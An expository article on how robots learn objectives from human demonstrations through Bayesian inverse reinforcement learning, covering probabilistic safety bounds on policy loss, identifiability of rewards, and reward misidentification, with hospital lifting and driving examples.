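# Safe Autonomy for Robots That Learn Their Objective from Human Demonstrations

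## How a robot learns an objective from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration means programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing code. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. Its factory lifting routine suits an average patient but may be wrong for someone with a particular back injury. Nobody on the ward can rewrite the software, but an experienced nurse can lift this patient a few times while the robot keeps a record. The robot then has to work out from that record how it should lift.

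Each demonstration is a list of situations and the action the nurse took in each, without the nurse's reasons. The nurse may have moved slowly to keep the patient's spine straight, or just because of tiredness. An engineer could try to write the reason into the robot directly, as a formula that scores lifts. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, Brown (2025) considers this very hard and error-prone even for experts in the task. Demonstrations are often much easier to get, though they are ambiguous and noisy.

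### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. It has states, the situations the robot can be in, and actions, its options in each state. For the lifting robot, a state might include the angles of its joints, the patient's posture and the pressure where the arms touch the body, and an action might be a set of motor torques. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect this probability once the current ones are known. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state.

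The last component is the reward function R, which expresses the objective by scoring states. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) gives two examples. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A mobile robot on its way to a goal might get a reward at every moment equal to minus its distance from the goal.

A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, not just at the next step. Rewards further off usually count for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward that arrives after t steps counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Since the robot cannot be sure what its actions will lead to, it averages over the possible futures. The result is the expected return, or value, of the policy:

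$$V^{\pi}(R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right]$$

The related Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. If R is known, finding the best policy is a planning problem that is well understood, though hard in practice. When a robot learns from demonstrations, R is unknown.

Most of the work in this area narrows the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the state:

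$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s)$$

Here φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. The assumption is weaker than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the state. It also implies that the value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π.

In an invented example, a lift has two features, how far the patient's spine bends and how long the lift takes. A slow lift involves 1 unit of bending and 5 of time, and a quick lift involves 3 of each. With weights of −0.75 on bending and −0.25 on time, the slow lift is worth −2 and the quick one −3, so slow is better by 1. With the weights swapped, the slow lift is worth −4 and the quick one is still worth −3, so quick is better by 1. The robot is trying to learn the two weights, which determine which lift is better. Multiplying both weights by the same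 positive number would change no decision, so Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the weights' absolute values to sum to 1, as the weights in this example do.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning is the simpler way to turn the nurse's lifts into a policy. It trains the policy to output the nurse's action for each recorded state, much as an image classifier learns to output labels. This requires no planning and little compute, but small copying errors can compound over a long task.

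In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot first infers a reward function under which the nurse's actions make sense, then plans a policy that does well by that reward. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998, but control engineers had been studying essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Brown describes cloning as learning the "how" of a task without the "why", and argues that a robot without the "why" may fail to generalise to new situations, which is dangerous where the stakes are high.

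Suppose the next bed is 20 centimetres higher than any bed in the demonstrations. The cloned policy has no demonstration at that height to copy, so its output depends on how it extrapolates from its training. The inferred reward still applies, because the robot can measure how far a spine bends at the new height and plan a lift that keeps the bending small. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues more generally that the reward function is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task, and that the robot can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes.

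The learned reward function is not guaranteed to work in a new state. The features must still mean the same thing there, the robot needs a usable model of what its actions do there, and, most importantly, the weights must be right. Many different reward functions can explain the same few demonstrated lifts equally well, so the robot may learn the wrong weights.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

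Because of that last problem, Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian IRL, in which the robot keeps a probability distribution over all the candidate reward functions instead of choosing one, and updates it as demonstrations come in. Most of the risk measures in this field start from this distribution.

The calculation begins with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any demonstration. If nothing is known about the reward, the prior can give every reward function within some bounds the same probability. If most states probably don't matter, a prior that concentrates each state's reward near zero is better. For tasks with a definite goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near the extremes, so that most states score low and a few score high.

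Next comes the demonstrator model, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their reward function. The usual one is that better actions are exponentially more likely. If the person's reward function is R, the probability that they take action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), and the probability of a whole set of demonstrations D is the product over its state–action pairs:

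$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,b)}}$$

The denominator sums over all the actions b the person could have taken. Multiplying the terms together is valid only if the person is pursuing the reward rather than experimenting, and follows the same rule throughout.

The rationality parameter β (c in some papers) expresses how reliably the person picks the best action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the model gives the better one a probability of e^β/(e^β + 1). At β = 0 this is 0.5, so the person chooses at random. At β = 1 it is 0.73, and at β = 10 it is above 0.999. Only the difference between the two values matters, so the probabilities are the same for the lifts worth −2 and −3.

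Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the reward posterior, the probabilities the robot gives to the candidates after seeing the demonstrations:

$$P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R)$$

The two earlier sets of weights, one that mostly penalises bending and one that mostly penalises time, each start with a probability of one half. For simplicity, a whole lift counts as a single choice between slow and quick. At β = 1, one slow lift by the nurse raises the probability that bending is what matters from 0.5 to 0.73, and three slow lifts raise it to 0.95. At β = 10, one slow lift raises it past 0.999, and one quick lift would have raised the probability of the other set just as far. So β sets how much the robot infers from each lift. If the person is less consistent than a high β assumes, the robot can become confident in the wrong weights.

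### Sampling the posterior

With two candidates this is arithmetic. With a continuous range of weights there is usually no formula for the posterior, so the robot draws a sample from it instead. Ramachandran and Amir do this with a random walk through the space of reward functions, which they call PolicyWalk:

1. Pick a reward function at random and solve the planning problem for it, which gives the best policy and the Q-values.
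2. Propose a small change to the reward function.
3. Check whether the old policy is still the best one under the proposed reward. If it isn't, plan again, starting from the old policy. This usually takes only a few rounds, since the new policy tends to differ only slightly.
4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current reward function. If the ratio is above 1, move to the proposal. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay put.
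5. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses only a ratio, so the unknown constant that would make the probabilities sum to 1 cancels out. In the long run the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the list of recorded positions can be used in place of the posterior. Neighbouring entries are similar, so users of the method commonly discard some. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which the samplers ran for 100 warm-up steps and then 200 to 1,000 more, keeping only every other sample.

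Given a sample of a thousand reward functions, Ramachandran and Amir would average them and plan for the average. They prove that the resulting policy has the lowest expected policy loss. A policy's loss under a reward function is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy for that function. This approach is sensible if only the average loss matters, but the policy may do very badly under some of the less likely reward functions in the sample.

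The main drawback is computation time, because any proposal in the walk can require solving another planning problem. Brown reports that earlier Bayesian methods take days when the input is images, and that a faster method takes minutes but also needs people to judge which of two recorded attempts is better. Computing Q-values from a reward function takes a full planning run, but the reverse is one short calculation, since the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The ValueWalk algorithm, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore avoids most of the planning by walking mainly through Q-values and converting them into rewards afterwards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the walk with a neural network trained to output an approximate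 posterior. Its method is the first in Bayesian IRL to learn from raw pixels, and two of its test tasks are Atari games.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has been used in the real world for some time, for example in Google Maps route planning and in vehicles driving through heavy traffic. But Bajgar and colleagues point out that these large applications generally learn a single best-guess reward function, without recording how uncertain that guess is.

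### How people give demonstrations to real robots

For a real robot, somebody has to produce the list of states and actions that the mathematics starts from. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of doing so. A person can guide the robot's arm by hand, or control it remotely with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm that the robot mirrors. They can also do the task themselves on video, but then software has to reconstruct the motion and translate it to the robot's body.

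Guiding a robot by hand seems to work best for collecting small amounts of data. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks. Wrapping a cable around a fixture took about 24 seconds by hand guidance and more than a minute by joystick or hand gestures. The robot succeeded at this task in only 58% of its replays of the hand-guided demonstrations, and less often with the other two methods. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) also found hand guidance the most intuitive, and policies trained on its data did best on two tasks out of three. The third task needed a strong push, which a record of positions doesn't capture. Their users still preferred remote control for collecting data in bulk, because moving the arm by hand is tiring and the robot has to replay every demonstration afterwards.

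Collecting demonstrations by remote control is slow. In the setup of *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), it took two people and produced 38 demonstrations per person-hour, compared with 214 for filming a person doing the task. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) found that operators lasted about 62 minutes at a screen before discomfort set in, and 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. Remote control also requires a robot, resetting the scene after each attempt, and someone to watch that nothing goes wrong.

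Companies with enough money can pay for all this on a huge scale, and the Maniformer team's collection runs to more than 200,000 hours. An archive like that can teach a robot a great deal about lifting and gripping in general, but it contains nothing about how to lift a particular patient with a particular back injury. The robot depends on the nurse to show it that, and the nurse will not lift an injured person fifty times just to collect data.

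## What "safe" means when the objective is unknown

A hospital that buys a lifting robot will want to know that the robot is safe before it touches a patient. The machinery standard ISO 12100, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adopts, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that risk combines the severity of an injury with its probability. To apply this definition, somebody has to list the possible harms and weigh them against each other. The nurse knows much of this for the lifting robot, but nobody has written down how much bending this patient's spine can take, or how much extra time is worth taking to avoid it.

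Brown and Niekum therefore define safety relative to the nurse's reward function. They call a policy safe to the extent that the robot can bound, with high confidence, how much worse the policy does under that function than the best possible policy.

### Policy loss

The gap between the two policies is the policy loss, which Brown and Niekum call the expected value difference:

$$\text{Loss}(\pi,R^*)=V^{*}(R^*)-V^{\pi}(R^*)$$

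Here R* is the nurse's true reward function and V*(R*) is the value of the best possible policy under it. In the earlier example, weights of −0.75 on bending and −0.25 on time made a slow lift worth −2 and a quick one −3. If those are the nurse's weights, a robot that always lifts slowly has a loss of 0 and one that always lifts quickly has a loss of 1. If the weights are swapped, the slow robot has a loss of 1 and the quick one has a loss of 0.

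The robot never observes R*, so it cannot calculate its true loss. It can calculate the loss under each candidate reward function and the probability of each candidate. Three slow lifts by the nurse, with β = 1, raised the probability of the bending-averse weights to just over 0.95. A robot that lifts slowly therefore has a loss of 0 with that probability, and otherwise a loss of 1.

Brown and Niekum summarise such a spread of losses by its value at risk (VaR), the level that the policy's loss stays at or below with a chosen probability α. Here the VaR is 0 at α = 0.95 and 1 at α = 0.99, so the same robot can pass or fail depending on α. They suggest choosing α based on how catastrophic a failure could be and how risk-averse the user is. Since the robot estimates the VaR from a limited sample of reward functions, they also give the estimate a confidence level of 1 − δ, usually 95%.

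The loss compares the robot's policy with the best policy for the nurse's reward, not with what the nurse did. If the nurse was tired and one lift was clumsy, the robot isn't aiming to copy it. The loss also averages over all the situations the robot might start in, even if the nurse demonstrated only a few.

### Why the units need fixing

A loss of 1 has no meaning on its own, since multiplying both of the nurse's weights by 10 would turn it into a loss of 10. Fixing the scale of the weights prevents this, but the loss is still hard to interpret because it depends on how engineers chose to measure the features.

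Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss by that of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{Normalised loss}(\pi,R^*)=\frac{V^{*}(R^*)-V^{\pi}(R^*)}{V^{*}(R^*)-V^{\text{rand}}(R^*)}$$

Normalised loss divides a policy's loss by that of a random policy, so the best policy scores 0 and a random one scores 1. With the bending-averse weights, choosing between the two lifts by coin toss is worth −2.5 on average, a loss of 0.5. Always lifting quickly loses 1, so its normalised loss is 1/0.5 = 2. Multiplying the weights by 10 gives 10/5, which is still 2. A nurse who knows nothing about reward functions can therefore ask for a robot that loses at most 5% of what a random one would.

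That percentage can still mislead, because it depends on how bad random behaviour is. Random motor torques in an arm holding a patient would injure almost anyone. If injuries were all that mattered and a random policy injured every patient, a normalised loss of 1% would mean one injury per hundred lifts. Trinh and colleagues also propose measuring the percentage improvement over a baseline policy, such as one already known to be safe but inefficient.

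### The three problems

Brown and Niekum use this definition to pose three problems. In each, the robot has a set of demonstrations and a model of the environment that lacks only the reward function. Writing VaR_α for the value at risk at level α, the problems are:

1. Policy evaluation: given any policy π, find an upper bound on VaR_α(Loss(π, R*)) that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
2. Policy improvement: given a baseline policy π, find a new policy π′ such that, with confidence 1 − δ, VaR_α(Loss(π′, R*)) ≤ VaR_α(Loss(π, R*)).
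3. Demonstration sufficiency: given a learned policy π and a safety margin ε, decide whether VaR_α(Loss(π, R*)) < ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

On the ward, staff would use policy evaluation to check whether the factory lifting routine suits a patient with a back injury. If it doesn't, the robot uses the nurse's lifts to look for a better policy. If that policy's risk still exceeds the margin, the nurse demonstrates more lifts until the risk is within it. Policy improvement alone guarantees only that the new policy is no riskier than the old one, so the new policy can still be dangerous.

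### Risk about the reward and risk about events

A robot can do badly because it misunderstands what the nurse wants or because of bad luck. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, call these epistemic and aleatoric risk. More demonstrations can settle whether the nurse cares more about bending or about time, but a patient may still cough halfway through a lift and shift their weight.

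The bound on policy loss considers the tail only of the uncertainty about the reward. A policy's value is already an average over everything that might happen, so the calculation averages out chance events during a lift, such as a cough, before it takes the VaR. Even at α = 0.999, the VaR doesn't cover the risk that a particular lift goes badly by chance, only the risk of an unlucky draw of the reward function.

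Other methods deal with unlucky events. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, samples many possible futures for each velocity the robot could choose, then subtracts a penalty from that velocity's score based on the average risk in the worst of those futures. A velocity that occasionally leads to a collision therefore scores badly, even if its average outcome is good.

### Other things people mean by "safe"

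Robotics has traditionally equated safety with physical safety, which *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) defines as staying out of a set of unsafe physical states. Collisions, falls and excessive forces are typical examples. Applying this definition requires no knowledge of anyone's reward function. Neither physical safety nor bounded policy loss guarantees the other. A robot can keep every force within its limit and still lift a patient in a way that aggravates an old injury. It can also be nearly optimal on average and occasionally exceed a force limit. For this reason, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) accepts an approximately optimal policy for the objective but requires safety to be verified separately.

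Safety can also mean that nobody gets hurt while the robot is still learning. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, call this safe exploration and distinguish it from safe execution afterwards. Safe exploration matters most for robots that learn by trial and error. For example, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy that starts out safe will probably stay close to safe through a series of updates, though the guarantee weakens as the number of updates grows. A robot that learns from a nurse's demonstrations doesn't need to try out actions on patients, and Brown and Niekum's bound applies to its final policy. But Sinha and colleagues point out that demonstrations can be dangerous too, because recording how to handle a dangerous situation may require exposing people to it.

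A third meaning is that the robot should be as cautious as the person who taught it. Suppose one driver always takes 30 minutes to get to work, and another takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 70 on the fifth. Both average 30 minutes, so if the reward is negative travel time, their policy losses are equal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that standard imitation methods ignore this difference. Their own method is designed to match the demonstrator's whole distribution of returns. Brown and colleagues don't match the demonstrator's caution, because they want policies that can be safer than the demonstrations.

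The robot may still need to know how cautious its teacher is in order to learn the right reward. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) reports a test with simulated teachers who stated preferences about how a robot should move among pedestrians. The learned rewards led to lower policy loss when the learner correctly assumed the teacher's attitude to risk.

### From a small bound to a safe robot

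Suppose the robot reports that its policy loss is almost certainly small. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, recommend that anyone who claims a robot is safe should name the outcome they are protecting and the assumptions they rely on. For bounded policy loss, the argument needs five premises:

1. The demonstrator is pursuing some reward function.
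2. The robot's features can express that reward function.
3. The demonstrator model correctly describes how the reward function leads to the demonstrator's actions.
4. The places where the robot will work resemble the environment in its model.
5. Policy loss captures harm, so a policy with a small loss does little harm.

The first four premises can each fail on an ordinary ward. The nurse may have no consistent aim, the robot may have no way to sense pain, the nurse may be less reliable than β implies, and the next patient may be much heavier than any in the model. In any of these cases, the true loss could be well above the bound. The premise about harm can fail even when the bound is correct.

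### Does policy loss capture harm?

Suppose one robot lifts patients perfectly except that it drops someone once in every thousand lifts. If each drop reduces reward by 1 unit, the robot's average policy loss is 0.001 per lift. A second robot that never drops anyone but is slow enough to lose 0.001 on every lift has the same average loss. At 20 lifts a day, though, the first robot will drop somebody about every 50 days. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if it is severe enough, so they would call only the drops a safety issue. They also warn that an average can be a poor guide when a system meets only a few cases, such as a dozen lifts of one patient, who is either dropped or not.

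The rule that the weights' absolute values sum to 1 limits how heavily a reward function can penalize a drop. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and a drop counts once, the penalty can't exceed 1. A penalty of 10,000 would make the loss 10 per lift, which nobody would miss, but the rule doesn't allow it. If a nurse dreads drops more than anything, her reward function can only put smaller weights on everything else, and the drops still add at most 0.001 to the loss. Dividing by the loss of a random policy doesn't help if that policy would drop nearly everyone. So either the margin ε has to be small enough to exclude the rarest harm that matters, or the engineers have to give the drop feature a much larger scale.

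Another remedy is to change the loss. Brown and Niekum note in a companion paper, *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that any loss that depends on a policy and a reward function can replace theirs. For instance, the robot could average over only the worst 0.1% of lifts under each candidate reward, so that the drop would count in full.

A demonstrator who cares too little about the patient is a harder problem than one who makes mistakes. If a nurse cares about the patient's back but makes mistakes, the definition still works, because it compares the robot with the best policy for what the nurse wants. But if the nurse's true weights are −0.75 on time and only −0.25 on bending, a robot that always lifts quickly has a policy loss of 0, because the formula uses only the demonstrator's reward. If the patient's weights are the other way round,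 the same robot has a normalised loss of 2 by the patient's reward. Sinha and colleagues class this failure as misalignment, in which the robot violates the values of the people it affects, even if its user means well. More lifts from the same nurse would only make the robot more certain of the wrong weights, so the hospital has to choose its demonstrators carefully.

A robot that does nothing never hurts anyone by touching them and stays within every force limit, but its policy loss is large because the patient is still in bed. It seems odd to call this robot unsafe. Tsai and colleagues treat protection as separate from success. In their view, if a robot can't work out how to move a lamp without toppling a pitcher, and so leaves both alone, it has failed at its task but kept the pitcher safe.

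But doing nothing can be harmful, especially once a robot has started acting. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water made an emergency stop in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt was only 5.3 degrees. Freezing is more serious when the robot is holding a patient. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot that constantly stops is also useless. Policy loss has the advantage of penalising excessive caution, but it adds the penalty for being useless to the penalty for hurting people, combining both in a single number.

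*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows how much that single number can leave out. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so if only survival matters, the policy loss of choosing either over the other is 0. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without it.

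They define harm as how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action, here leaving the patient untreated. Harm is zero if the person is no worse off. Benefit is defined the same way for being better off. They prove that an action's advantage over the default, in expected utility, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. Policy loss depends only on the difference, so it is the same for both treatments.

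Whether a robot that does nothing causes harm also depends on the default. If the default is to leave the patient in bed, the robot causes no harm, and its policy loss consists entirely of missed benefit. But if a nurse would lift the patient by default, the robot could harm the patient by keeping the nurse away. The demonstrations don't determine the default, so somebody has to choose it.

Penalising harmful actions in the reward function is not enough either. Richens and colleagues prove that any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the system retrains after the change. The proof assumes that people care about outcomes and not just about which action the system took, and that the system has at least two alternatives to the default. The theorem shows that such a change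 exists, not that it is likely, so it is less of a concern for a robot that does one job in one ward. Measuring harm their way also requires more than the robot's usual model, because the transition function doesn't give the probability that a patient who died would have lived under a different action.

How far policy loss tracks harm in practice is partly an empirical question, and the companion paper by Brown and Niekum offers a little evidence. They simulated a car that is travelling faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and has to change lanes to avoid collisions. The robot saw a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random without hitting anything. It then calculated a bound, with 95% confidence on the 0.95 VaR, for each of three policies:

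| Policy | Average collisions | Bound on policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 |

The bounds rank the policies correctly, which is impressive after one demonstration, but they are close together. The policy that never hits anything has a bound of 0.85, probably because the demonstration doesn't establish how much lanes matter. Going from no collisions to nearly 14 raises the bound by only 0.24, so a margin of 1.1 would approve a car that ignores traffic. More demonstrations should widen the gap, but somebody would still have to count collisions to know where to set the margin.

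## Why demonstrations leave the objective open, and why that matters in new situations

In the highway simulation, one demonstration left the robot uncertain about how much lanes mattered to the driver, and more driving would have reduced that uncertainty. But even unlimited demonstrations would leave some uncertainty about the reward function, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. This remaining uncertainty does no harm on the road where the driver gave the demonstrations, but it can on a different road.

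### Different rewards, same behaviour

Rescaling the rewards doesn't change any decision, so this ambiguity is harmless in every environment. It does slightly complicate learning under the exponential demonstrator model, because rewards ten times larger predict the same actions as a β ten times larger. The robot therefore has to assume one to learn the other.

Another change, reward shaping, moves reward between earlier and later steps. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for a step from s to the next state s′ as follows:

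$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

On any path, the robot gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. These changes cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. For example, if γ is 0.9, shaping might add 90 to the reward for reaching the bedside and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step. Discounted by one step, the 100 is worth 90, so no plan gains or loses from the shaping.

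*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a further change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 5 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the action's expected reward unchanged.

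Shaping and redistribution provably account for all the ambiguity under ideal conditions, where the demonstrator follows the exponential model exactly, with a known β, and the robot has seen enough to know the probability of every action in every state. The reward functions that remain all rank policies in the same order, so the robot can safely pick any of them in the original environment. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the robot learns less. The remaining reward functions have the same best actions but can differ in how bad the other actions are. An imperfect demonstrator is more informative because, under the exponential model, it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

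### What goes wrong in another environment

Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those three moves, and another gives 2 for each diagonal move but −1 for the straight one. Both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right. With matching numbers for the other directions, a demonstrator would behave identically under either function. If the floor then dries and the robot always moves in the direction it tries to go, a step to the right gives a reward of 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

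Their theorem shows that after any change in the transition function, even in a single state, some reward functions that produce identical behaviour in the old environment have different optimal policies in the new one. This holds for every demonstrator model in which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including the exponential model and the optimal demonstrator. A stronger version holds whatever policy the robot observed. The reward functions that fit that policy include pairs that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment, which is as far apart as two reward functions can be.

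Even a tiny difference in probabilities is enough, because the theorem puts no limit on how much reward can move between outcomes. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one of two equally likely outcomes and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the average unchanged. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the same adjustment changes the average by 20, which may be more than everything else at stake.

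Shaping causes the same problem when the robot plans with a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. With γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9, the penalty of 100 after the bedside is discounted to 80 rather than 90, so the robot gains 10 from shaping alone by going to the bedside. In this case, the theorem's only further condition is that the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Nobody knows a nurse's exact discount factor, so some mismatch is likely.

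These results assume that the reward can be any function of the state, the action and the next state. The lifting robot's reward, w·φ(s), depends only on the current state. This rules out redistribution without shaping, so the theorem about transition functions no longer applies. Skalse and Abate warn that such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it too. A nurse who dislikes sudden jolts cares about the change from one state to the next, and the robot's reward can represent that only if its states include speed. If rewards can depend on the action as well as the current state, a mixture of shaping and redistribution is also still possible, and that mixture depends on the transition function.

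The theorems also describe the worst case. They show that a disastrous reward function fits the evidence, but not that the robot will choose it. If the true reward is probably simple and the robot prefers simple candidates, the risk depends on how much those candidates differ. I don't find this very reassuring without knowing what "simple" means for the task, because even a very simple reward function can leave the important question open.

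### The two-route example

Suppose a robot has to cross a grid of white and red cells. Each white cell carries a penalty of 1, and each red cell carries a penalty of r. The robot doesn't know r. The demonstrator can reach the goal through 4 white cells, or through 1 red cell and 1 white one, and takes the white route. If the demonstrator is minimizing the total penalty, 4 is at most r + 1, so r is at least 3.

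Now the robot starts somewhere else, where it can reach the goal through 1 red cell or 10 white ones. The red route is better only if r is below 10. The demonstration doesn't settle this, because it shows that r is above 3 but sets no upper limit. This didn't matter from the original start, where the best route is the same for every r above 3. The robot's starting position has changed, but the transition function hasn't. Fixing the scale of the weights doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because r is the ratio between two of them.

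Repeating the demonstration hardly helps. Treat each route as a single choice and set β to 1. The probability that the demonstrator takes the white route is then

$$P(\text{white route}\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-3)}}$$

This probability is 0.5 when r is 3, 0.88 when r is 5 and 0.999 when r is 10, and it can't go above 1. Repeated walks would gradually rule out values just above 3, but a hundred identical walks raise the odds of r = 20 relative to r = 10 by only about 10%.

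So the robot's answer depends mostly on its prior. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the lower-cost route. If the prior spreads r evenly between 0 and 20, the probability that the shortcut is right is 7/17, or 41%. If it spreads r evenly between 0 and 100, the probability is 7%. A prior that is even over the normalised weights, with both cells as costs, gives 64%. All three priors look neutral, but only the third makes the shortcut more likely to be right than the other route.

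### A known feature that the demonstrations never tested

The demonstrator's detour around the red cell gave at least some evidence about r. If the original grid had contained no red cells, the demonstration would have given none. Every available route would have crossed zero red cells, so r would have dropped out of the calculation and its posterior would have stayed at the prior (assuming the prior treats the weights as independent). The robot can detect this because it has a feature for red cells and can check that no available route varied that feature and that its probabilities for r haven't changed. It can then avoid red cells or ask about them. Inverse reward design, which treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, uses lava as an example of a feature missing from the original environment.

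It is harder to notice when a feature did vary but the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at various distances. Perhaps the laptop doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they couldn't control everything at once. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of a trajectory τ is

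$$P(\tau\mid w,\beta)\propto\exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probability. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is 0 and every weight on the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well.

A standard learner assumes the same β for every feature, so it would treat the varying distances as evidence that the laptop has little weight in the objective. More demonstrations of this kind would narrow its posterior around the wrong weight, and checking whether the posterior has moved from the prior wouldn't reveal the problem.

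### A hazard with no feature

The robot is in a worse position if it has no feature for the hazard. Suppose the lifting robot measures only bending and time, and a patient arrives with a drip in one arm. Two possible lifts bend the spine equally and take equally long, but one pulls out the tube. Every candidate reward function is a weighting of bending and time, so every candidate gives the two lifts the same score. The loss the robot calculates therefore leaves out this harm, and the robot can't detect the omission from its posterior, however unsure it is about the weights.

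Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* how badly a policy can fail when its reward model lacks one feature. They trained a simulated robot to feed a patient with a spoon. The reward model learned from comparisons, in which a simulated user picked the better of two recorded attempts. When the reward model could observe the food, the resulting policy succeeded 97% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The failure therefore came from the learned reward, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food either.

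Adding more raw measurements doesn't always fix this. In another task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model had all the information it needed about contact and force, but it failed even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened.

### Features that only seem to matter

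Extra features bring their own danger, since some of them will go along with success in the demonstrations without causing it. A robot that relies on such a feature suffers from causal confusion. Tien and colleagues made the first systematic study of it in learned reward functions. They trained on 52,326 comparisons, with everything relevant observable, and then checked how well each reward model predicted new comparisons and what happened when a robot optimised it:

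| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

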